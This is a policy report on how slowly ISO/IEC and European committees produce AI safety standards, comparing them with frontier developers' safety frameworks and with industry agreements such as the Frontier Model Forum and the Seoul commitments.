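Some of the knowledge that committees need is secret. AI developers may keep a test confidential to protect a commercial advantage, or because the details would help someone misuse a model. A test can also lose its value if its questions become public and end up in new models' training data. Committee drafts go to dozens of national bodies, and competitors' employees may be among the readers. An expert may therefore know that a proposed method has failed inside their company but be unable to explain why. The resulting delay is hard to estimate because companies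 do not publish lists of what they withhold.

In a project with this problem, the committee may still be arguing about basic definitions at the committee draft stage. The draft may list several test methods without choosing one, or leave numerical limits blank. The committee may also turn the planned standard into a Technical Specification or Technical Report. This is often sensible, because it lets the committee publish what it knows without pretending the question is settled.

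### Wide agreement leads to general text

Even when the science is clear, countries may want different rules. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees cited the four-fifths rule, which the United States uses to look for discrimination. Under this rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. If an employer accepts 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which would raise concern. The interviewee said using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom, so an international committee would struggle to include the rule as a requirement.

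General-purpose AI makes agreement harder because it affects many industries. A committee on shipping containers can focus on the people who make, move and load them, but hospitals, banks, schools and employers may all use the same language model and need different things from a standard.

Committees often settle disagreements by requiring a process instead of a result. For example, three delegations might want an AI system to pass 90%, 95% and 99% of a set of safety tests, respectively. They may never agree on a number, but all three could accept a rule that each company must "set and document an appropriate threshold". The committee can then publish the standard, but a company that chooses 60% might still comply.

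Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards to compare requiring a process with requiring a result. An auditor can usually check whether a company followed a process, but the company may treat it as a formality. A required result gives companies more freedom to choose their methods, but it can be hard to audit and companies may game the measure. Schiff notes that ISO/IEC reports on robustness and bias discuss performance but often don't set precise limits.

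Roberts and Ziosi argue that process standards adapt better to new technology, so general text can be useful when a revision can take years. But the published standard may leave out the most specific safety practices. A reader comparing drafts may find that a number has become "an appropriate level", or that an instruction to run a particular test has become an instruction to have a testing policy.

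### When slowness is useful

Some delay improves a standard. It gives more people time to examine the draft, including people its authors did not consult. It can also prevent a committee from choosing a poor method that companies then build into their systems and are reluctant to change. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the faster procedures at ISO and IEC involve less rigorous scrutiny, which could give companies too much influence.

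Economic theory supports part of this defence. In Simcoe's model, some delay is worthwhile because the competing technologies improve while the committee deliberates. The delay becomes excessive when participants have a private interest in winning and cannot easily compensate each other. Earlier drafts of Simcoe's study also found that later documents cited slower standards more often. This may mean that the slower standards were better, or that they were more important and firms fought harder over them as a result.

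Theories of this kind, such as Farrell and Simcoe's, usually judge a committee by what its participants gain. But a safety standard is mainly supposed to protect people outside the committee, who bear the risk while it deliberates. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for a safety standard than for a plug or file format standard, unless something else protects those people in the meantime.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a test available today would prevent 40 accidents a year, and a better one available in two years would prevent 60. If the committee adopts the first test and keeps it for six years, it prevents 240 accidents. If it waits for the better test, it prevents none for two years and then 60 a year for four years, which also makes 240. The committee should therefore adopt the first test now if it could replace it within six years,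 and wait only if it would otherwise keep the weaker test for longer.

The first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could easily remain in place for six years, so committees have good reason to be careful about putting a specific test into a full standard.

However, this argument assumes that the committee uses the extra time to find a better test. New experiments and comments from people who had not seen the draft can improve the result, but waiting for a part-time expert to return, or for one of two companies to give in, is much less likely to. Some of the delay in older committees was probably avoidable. According to figures that Farrell and Simcoe cite, the IEC took an average of 87 months to develop a standard in 1991, but by 1999 it was finishing a fifth of its standards in less than three years.

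Companies can also act before the committee finishes. In the example, a group of companies could use the weaker test for two years and then switch to the better one when the standard appears. This would prevent 320 accidents over the six years, compared with 240 under either of the other plans. In Farrell and Saloner's model, committees similarly worked better if members could also act on their own during the negotiations. The safety benefit depends on the companies' willingness to give up the first test. If they have invested heavily in it, they may become the next group to hold out.

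## How far AI safety standards trail what developers do

Standards lag industry practice both in the time between leading firms adopting a practice and a formal standard requiring it, and in the content the standard still leaves out when it is published. The length of a project is a poor guide to this lag, because a committee can spend four years on a standard without falling behind the industry, as long as it starts early enough.

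ISO and IEC are more than three years behind frontier AI developers on tests for dangerous capabilities. But the developers' frameworks leave out much of what older risk management standards contain.

### Measuring the time

The time can be measured in four steps:

1. Define the practice narrowly enough that two readers would agree on whether a document requires it.
2. Find the earliest public evidence that a leading developer had adopted it.
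3. Find the first ISO/IEC document that requires it. In these documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so guidance does not count.
4. Subtract the first date from the second. If no document requires the practice yet, use the current date and treat the answer as a minimum.

The table applies this method to four practices. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

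| Practice | Early public evidence | First ISO/IEC text that requires it | Lag in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | March 2023, when OpenAI reported them for GPT-4 | None found | At least 40 months |
| Capability thresholds | September 2023, in Anthropic's first framework | None found | At least 34 months |
| Safeguards on model weights | September 2023, in the same framework | None specific to weights; ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general | At least 34 months for a specific rule |
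| Incident reporting | 2025 at the latest, in Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks | ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), but only for telling users | None for telling users; still open for a common format |

The dates given for developers are the latest possible, since a company may adopt a practice before publishing anything about it. They are also the dates when the first company acted. The lag would be shorter if measured from when most of its rivals had followed.

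The ISO/IEC column relies partly on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more. The unfinished documents included a series on testing AI, guidance on the risks of generative AI and a list of data elements for reporting incidents. The data sheet lists only the major documents, so a minor one could contain something relevant.

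The gap on testing could grow much wider. The part of the series that covers benchmarking and red teaming was still a proposal in April 2026. If the proposal vote opened that month and the project took all the time normally allowed, the document would be published around December 2029, almost seven years after OpenAI's report on GPT-4. It might only describe how to run a test, without requiring any developer to look for dangerous capabilities.

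In the row on weights, whether there is a lag depends on the definition in the first step. ISO/IEC 27001 existed long before frontier AI, and it requires a company to assess and treat the risks to its information, which would include model weights. If that general requirement counts, there is no lag. But the standard does not specify how much stronger the protection should be for a model that could help someone make a weapon, which Anthropic's framework did address.

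### Did the risk management standard take four to five years?

According to ITU, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop, which he called far too long. SC 42 approved the project for that standard, ISO/IEC 23894, in February 2019, and the standard came out in February 2023. That is about four years, the low end of Meserole's range. A five-year count would have to include work done before SC 42 approved the project.

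However, ISO/IEC 23894 appeared seven months before Anthropic's first framework, so it was not late in the sense used here. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI, and covers how an organisation should identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks of an AI system. Its weakness is that it contains only guidance, with no requirements that a company could fail to meet, and that the committee wrote it with earlier and narrower AI systems in mind.

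### What the frameworks and the standards each leave out

The most detailed comparison is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and some safety standards from other fields, such as medical devices. The table summarises the main differences at each step of risk management.

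| Step | In some or all frameworks, but rarely in the standards | In the standards, but often missing from the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Organising the work | Incident reporting and testing by outsiders | Adequate resources and continual improvement |
| Setting limits | Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities | Reasons for each limit, and a link to likelihood and severity |
| Finding risks | A named list of catastrophic risks | A definition of risk and a systematic search for new ones |
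| Analysing risks | Quick tests that trigger fuller ones | A way to turn test results into a level of risk |
| Deciding what to do | Set responses, such as stopping development | Evaluation both before and after safeguards |

Developers' safety frameworks are more specific about AI than the standards are. Microsoft, for example, first looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, which saves effort when a developer has many risks to cover. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which explains how to deal with safety in standards, covers risk analysis in detail but has no such step. Google tests its models with added tools and software because outsiders are likely to build more capable systems around a model after its release.

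The standards explain what a limit means better than developers' frameworks do. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A developer's threshold usually describes something the model could do, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks rarely state how likely someone would be to use this help or how many people might die.

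This makes thresholds hard to compare. Suppose a company labels two risks "high". The first has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, an average of 10 deaths a year. The second has a one-in-100 chance each year of killing 100 people, an average of one. If the company's framework doesn't state likelihood and severity, readers can't see the tenfold difference in average deaths. Anthropic explains its levels more than most companies do. It modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, but those don't specify probabilities either.

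Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of flight data available to aviation regulators. A number chosen today might be little more than a guess. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard require developers to justify their thresholds, explain how they dealt with uncertainty and give their reasons for expressing the thresholds in words or figures.

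The comparison covers only what the five companies had published. A company may do more than its framework describes, or less, and several have since revised their frameworks.

### Where developers are behind

Much of the right-hand column of the table is old. The aviation figure, for example, comes from a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration document. Formal standards also describe structured ways of finding risks, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Researchers have barely explored how well these methods suit frontier AI. Developers more often mention threat modelling, in which they imagine how someone might misuse a model, but they rarely publish the results.

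Several frameworks also describe their risk assessment as "holistic" without explaining the term, and most pay little attention to whether the people responsible for safety have enough staff and money. An outsider would struggle to check either point.

ITU points out that developers' safety tests often look for unwanted capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks, rather than verify that a model is safe or reliable. A model could pass every such test and still give a patient dangerous advice. The tests were also voluntary, and the industry had no standard way to coordinate them.

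Standards trail industry practice on the specific tests and thresholds for frontier models, but are ahead of it on the method for deciding what the results mean. A group of companies writing minimum safety practices could save time by taking its definitions and basic structure from ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, then use its meetings to work on the tests, where the formal standards offer little help.

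### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an organisation can fail an audit against it. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, and choose controls to address what it finds. It must also audit itself and correct its mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify each one it leaves out. ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements since 2025 for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

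A certificate shows that an independent auditor found these processes in place within the part of the business the certificate covers. This is useful to know about a frontier AI developer, because a company with no clear responsibilities or records is unlikely to apply its own safety policy reliably.

The certificate does not show that any model passed a test, or that the company looked for dangerous capabilities, chose a sensible threshold or protected its model weights well enough to stop a skilled thief. A customer who cares about these points should ask which products the certificate covers and which controls the company left out, and should also read the model's test results.

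European regulators also found ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient. It does not meet all the AI Act's requirements on quality management, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, while preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe.

### Europe's missed deadlines

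The delay is unusually clear in the case of the AI Act, because the law set dates by which companies would need the standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They missed that deadline and then the extended deadline of August, which the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025.

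One cause was that the European committee, JTC 21, could not simply copy ISO/IEC texts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European draft accordingly excludes risks faced by organisations, according to its catalogue entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management*.

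Problems common to other committees also slowed this one. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission's representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. ETUC reported that, around that time, the experts on risk management were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in their draft. The Commission had found that the cybersecurity draft could not yet serve as a harmonised standard, so its drafters were rewriting it. The datasets group needed more contributions.

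CEN and CENELEC had taken emergency measures a month earlier. They asked for a small group of active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also decided to skip the final vote on any standard that did well at the enquiry stage. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This reduces the delay, but the first version may leave more out.

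Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could participate.

The EU then changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The final text, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason for postponing the rules:

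| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those used for sensitive purposes, such as education or essential services | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates let companies plan, but they also mean that the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

EN 18286 was finished first. Its enquiry was due to close on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission must check that a standard reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October, which was 41 months after the request.

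The other standards were still under development in late October. Work on the risk management standard began in April 2024, and the draft went out for enquiry in May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German comment period, so the standard is very unlikely to be published by the end of the year. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, so each company will still decide that level after the standard is published.

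### A code of practice in place of a standard

The harmonised standards will not cover most of the practices in the first table, because the Commission requested those standards for high-risk systems. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards to support them.

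The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to write a safety framework, test for severe risks, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. The Code covered all four practices in the table 28 months after OpenAI's report on GPT-4, while ISO and IEC still had no equivalent in July 2026.

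The experts did not need the votes of national delegations, but the Code has weaker legal force as a result. According to the European Parliament Research briefing, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. A developer can still use the Code to help show that it complies with the Act. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025.

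### How long companies need

Late standards also leave companies less time to prepare. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that build AI applications in fields such as finance, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. They included Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, and Helsing, a defence company. Under the timetable then in place, companies would have had about six months between the completion of the standards and the start of the rules, but they needed at least 12. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, estimates that preparing for just one standard takes six to 12 months.

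The interviewees also worried about the annual cost of compliance, overlaps with existing product rules, and the influence of large companies on the committees. Small firms outside the committees may not see a requirement until they have to meet it.

These findings call for some caution. AI companies and their investors benefit from later deadlines. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for a policy institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. The sample was also small, and most of the organisations in it build applications rather than frontier models. But the 12-month estimate is plausible, because a company has to compare the standard with its current practices, change its processes and collect evidence that the changes work.

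The postponement solved the problem for EN 18286, since companies have more than 13 months between its citation and 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply. It may not leave enough time for the risk management standard. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of the enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. If the risk management standard takes as long from the end of the German comment period, the Commission will cite it in early August 2027, four months before the rules apply. Companies can start with the draft, which DIN sells from €173.40, but they may have to redo some of the work if the final text changes.

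## How competing firms agree on a minimum safety practice

Rival companies can all gain from a safety practice that each would rather leave to the others. An agreement is therefore likely to last only if members lose something by dropping the practice, and if its wording is precise enough for someone to notice when a member has dropped it.

The best-known group in frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum, has published detailed reports on good practice, but they do not bind its members. Leading developers made one of their clearest joint promises in an agreement that two governments arranged in Seoul in May 2024.

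### Why four rivals would agree

In this invented example, four firms sell similar AI models, and a safety practice costs each firm 30 a year. Each firm that omits it adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident. An accident costs every firm 1,000 in lost sales and lawsuits, whoever caused it, so one firm's omission costs each of the four an average of 20 a year.

| Firms that omit the practice | Yearly chance of an accident | Cost to each firm that adopts | Cost to each firm that omits | Total cost |
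|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | – | 120 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 20 | 170 |
| 2 | 4% | 70 | 40 | 220 |
| 3 | 6% | 90 | 60 | 270 |
| 4 | 8% | – | 80 | 320 |

Each firm pays 30 a year if all four adopt the practice and 80 if all four omit it, so agreement saves each firm 50. But a firm that drops the practice while the others keep it saves the 30 that the practice costs and adds only 20 to its own expected losses, so it gains 10. It also adds 60 to the other three firms' combined expected losses. A firm gains 10 by omitting the practice however many of the others adopt it, so without a penalty all four omit it.

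More generally, let c be the cost of the practice, h the expected harm that one omission does to each firm, and n the number of firms. An agreement among all the firms benefits them if c is less than nh, but a firm acting alone adopts the practice only if c is less than h. Here h is 20 and nh is 80, so an agreement is useful for practices that cost between 20 and 80. Firms would adopt a cheaper practice without an agreement. A more expensive one would cost the firms more than it saved them even if they all adopted it, although it might still be worthwhile for the public, because the 1,000 doesn't include injuries to the public.

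An agreement can start without all four firms. If two adopt the practice, they pay 70 each, less than the 80 each would pay if no firm adopted it. The two firms outside the agreement pay only 40 each, though, so the members will want them to join.

### Who can supply the consequence

Adoption is the better choice only if omitting the practice costs the firm more than c − h, which is 10 in this example. Losing a customer contract can cost that much. If the contract earns the firm a profit of 15 a year and the firm would lose it by omitting the practice, the firm is 5 better off keeping the practice.

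Insurance makes the problem worse if the insurer covers the whole 1,000 and charges every firm the same premium, because a firm that omits the practice then saves 30 and bears none of the extra risk. If the insurer charges that firm 20 more to reflect its higher expected claims, the firm still gains 10. But an insurer that covers all four firms expects to pay out 80 more when one of them omits the practice, so it has a reason to charge that firm more than 30 extra. Covering two of the firms is enough to give it this reason, since it would expect to pay out 40 more. However, the firm could avoid the charge by moving to an insurer that covers no other firm in the industry.

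A regulator can fine firms that omit the practice or reward those that adopt it, for example by accepting the practice as evidence of compliance with a law. Even the prospect of a law may persuade firms to cooperate. In July 2023 President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum the following week, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). The timing suggests that political pressure mattered, although the companies had probably begun planning the group before the meeting.

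The firms could also punish each other. If one firm abandoned the practice and the other three did the same a year later, the first firm would gain 10 in the first year and lose 50 every year after that. This threat could stop selfish firms from abandoning the practice, but carrying it out would raise the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 8%. A safety group is better off relying on customers, insurers or regulators instead.

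### Choosing the founders and the practice

A small founding group can agree faster, but it covers fewer firms, and in the four-firm example every firm left out costs each of the others 20 a year. Founders can start small and add members later. The Forum began with four companies, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The founders also decide who runs the group. The Forum is a non-profit trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Its members' fees fund it, and it does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its operating revenue was about $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Each of the six members has one representative on the board, and most work on policy or public affairs, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Any practice the board adopts must still reach the engineers who test and release models.

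In *Our purpose*, a page from the time of the Frontier Model Forum's founding, the companies also promised outsiders a role, through an advisory board whose members would come from a range of backgrounds. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still promised an advisory board, but the current version mentions only the executive director and a board of member companies. Rivals may talk more freely without outsiders present, but nobody on the board represents the people an accident would injure.

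The first practice should deal with a harm that would hurt every member, and at least one member should already follow it, so the group knows it is feasible. It also helps if following the practice leaves a record that the firm can publish. A lawyer should check the subject against competition law before the members discuss it.

The Forum chose to concentrate on severe risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its first two issue briefs set out vocabulary, explaining what red teaming is and how to measure the computing power used in training. It did not publish briefs on security practices and on testing models for dangerous capabilities until July 2024, a year after its launch. Starting with vocabulary delays the first agreed practice, but without shared terms two firms may both agree to "red-team" a model and mean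 different things.

### Collecting what members already do

Next, the group needs to know what its members do now. A neutral secretariat can ask every member the same questions:

- What do you do, and to which models?
- At what point before or after release do you do it?
- Who carries it out, and how long does it take?
- What record does it leave, and which parts could you publish?

The secretariat can share a summary of members' answers without showing any firm its rivals' individual answers. This protects trade secrets, reduces the legal risk, and makes members more likely to admit to weak practices.

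Some of the material is already public. By early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had collected the published safety policies of 12 companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A survey of members can add the detail that these policies leave out.

The Forum has done most of its published work at this step. By the end of July 2026 it had produced 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The technical reports cover the main parts of a frontier safety framework:

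| Technical report | Date |
|---|---|
| Assessing a model's capabilities | April 2025 |
| Classifying risks and setting thresholds | June 2025 |
| Safeguards | June 2025 |
| Assessments by third parties | August 2025 |
| Managing advanced cyber risks | February 2026 |

The first report came out 21 months after the Forum's launch, within the 18 to 36 months an ISO standard usually takes. The next three followed within 15 weeks. A new consortium can be slow to start because it first has to build an organisation and agree on its terms.

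### Setting the floor

The group can now choose the floor, the least that every member must do. Suppose a survey of four firms finds that they give outside evaluators 5, 10, 15 and 30 working days to test a new model before release. If each firm votes only for a floor it already meets, the votes would go as follows.

| Proposed floor | Firms that would have to change | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
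| 5 days | 0 | 4 |
| 10 days | 1 | 3 |
| 15 days | 2 | 2 |
| 30 days | 3 | 1 |

If the group requires unanimity, it adopts five days. If it requires a majority, or even two-thirds, it adopts ten.

The five-day floor changes nothing at first, but it stops the firms from cutting their testing later, when one of them is in a hurry to release a model, and it tells newcomers what they will have to do. A 30-day target would improve safety more if firms met it, but three of the four would fail on the first day. The group could also adopt both, with five days as the requirement and a longer period as a recommendation. The document would then have to distinguish the two, as ISO does with "shall" and "should", or members will take credit for the recommendation while meeting only the requirement.

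Majority voting sets a higher minimum but may lead the outvoted firm to leave. In the first example, a firm that leaves pays 20 while the three that stay pay 50 each, so majority voting works only if leaving costs a firm more than 10. Unanimity avoids this problem but gives the slowest firm a veto. The veto matters less when no member follows the practice yet, because all four firms would save 50 by adopting it together. A group might therefore require unanimity for its first practice, while members can still leave easily, and move to a two-thirds vote once customers or regulators expect firms to belong.

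A minimum safety practice can be a process, a test or a threshold. The table applies each to the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Form | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Each member writes and follows a plan for assessing this risk | Members can keep their own methods | Two members may reach opposite conclusions about similar models |
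| Test | Each member runs a named test before release and publishes the score | Outsiders can compare members | Models may outgrow the test or learn its answers |
| Threshold | No member releases a model that scores above a set level without agreed safeguards | It limits the danger directly | It may stop a product, so members will find it hardest to accept |

A group can begin with the test and add a threshold after seeing a year of scores. Suitable tests may already exist. For example, the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders and several philanthropists finance, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators can use the test.

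The Forum has moved some way towards a common threshold. In May 2025 it published a brief on what it called an emerging consensus about when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Because the brief says "may", each company still decides for itself.

### Writing it so that outsiders can check

A testable practice specifies which firms must act, what they must do, what event triggers it, how much is required and what evidence they must publish. If one of these is missing, a firm can usually argue that it complied. For instance, "We give evaluators ten days" specifies the amount, but a firm could apply it to only one model in five.

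Precise wording also makes a penalty more effective, because it helps outsiders notice omissions. In the four-firm example, the average penalty per omission has to exceed 10. If outsiders notice only half of all omissions, the penalty for each one they notice has to exceed 20, and if they notice one in ten, it has to exceed 100. A customer willing to cancel a small contract may not be willing to impose a penalty that large.

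Before adopting a draft, the group can test it by giving two people outside the group the text and the public record of each member's last few releases. The two separately judge whether each release would have complied. If they disagree, the draft needs more work.

### Adopting and publishing it

When firms adopt the practice, it should be clear who has promised what. Someone with authority over each firm's releases needs to sign on its behalf, and the group should publish the full text, the names of the firms and the date the practice takes effect. A summary in a press release isn't enough, because outsiders need the exact words.

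In March 2025, the Forum proposed three tiers for sensitive evidence, such as the details of a test on biological weapons: some information for the public, some only for trusted experts and some for the company alone. A group can use such tiers as long as it decides in advance what belongs in the public one. Otherwise, a member that skipped a test could claim the results were secret.

The Frontier Model Forum has not taken this step with its technical reports. It describes its report on capability assessments as a "snapshot of current practices", and eight of its 18 issue briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. These documents describe what firms do and recommend what they might do, but no member has to follow them, so they are not minimum safety practices. A group could turn many of them into minimum practices with little extra research.

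This caution has some merit, since a binding rule could lock in a poor test. Companies may also describe their work more openly if their descriptions won't become obligations. But a member that does less than the reports describe breaks no promise, so the reports cannot solve the problem in the four-firm example.

### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the Forum went further and had all its members sign an agreement on sharing information. It had spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers to define the scope and the legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers information of three types:

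- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks

Rivals accept this kind of sharing more readily than a costly test. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so each firm gets useful warnings as well as giving them. The Forum tried this before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

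The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 records that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to write guidance and build test data on prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside the group, starting with other frontier AI developers.

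This is useful work, but the agreement allows members to share warnings without requiring them to. The progress report does not give the number of warnings or name the companies that sent them, so an outsider cannot tell whether all six members contribute or a few send most of the warnings. The group could fix this without revealing secrets. For example, members could agree to warn each other within five working days of confirming a serious jailbreak, and the Forum could publish an annual count of warnings from each member.

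In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished this voluntary sharing from formal incident reporting. For example, a developer might informally brief a government about a new capability or an early test result, and the two would decide together what was useful to share. The distinction may encourage companies to share information before they are sure that anything is wrong. It also means the Forum's arrangement does not replace a duty to report incidents.

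### The Seoul commitments

Governments can also convene an agreement. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included all six members of the Forum, as well as Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

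*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) centers on eight commitments, and the text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| | What each company agrees to do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Only what the company publishes |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Whether the thresholds and reasons are public |
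| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Whether the explanation is public |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold | Whether the plan is public; the decisions may not be |
| V | Keep improving its methods | Very little, as the text sets no amount |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and enough resources | Very little |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out these commitments | Whether it has published anything |
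| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Whether the explanation is public |

The strongest promise, in the fourth commitment, is that a company will not develop or release a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one with a high tolerance for risk can keep this promise easily. Companies should take advice from trusted bodies, including their home governments, and choose thresholds that make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them, but the text sets no minimum level. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

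The text also has several exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share the details with trusted bodies. It may also change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly.

One of the companies' promises meets the definition of a minimum safety practice. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone could then check whether a company had done so, and METR's list showed which ones had. The promise required a process, which helped a varied group of companies agree, and the summit gave them a deadline and an audience. A company could keep the promise with a weak framework, but it could not credibly claim to have a framework if it had published none.

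The two governments brought in more companies than the Forum had, including Chinese companies that were not members, and obtained a public promise from each. But a summit ends after a few days, while the Forum has staff who can spend months working out how to run a test.

### Principles and pledges from late 2026

Two recent agreements had more political prominence than the Forum's reports but contain less that an outsider could check.

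The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In a news report at the time, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

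The Call's commitments vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management. Companies and governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. This could become a testable practice, but the Call does not specify the format or a date. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

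The Dumfries House Principles are even more general. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them in confidential talks. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December, including "prudence at the frontier is common sense". *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, lists all ten.

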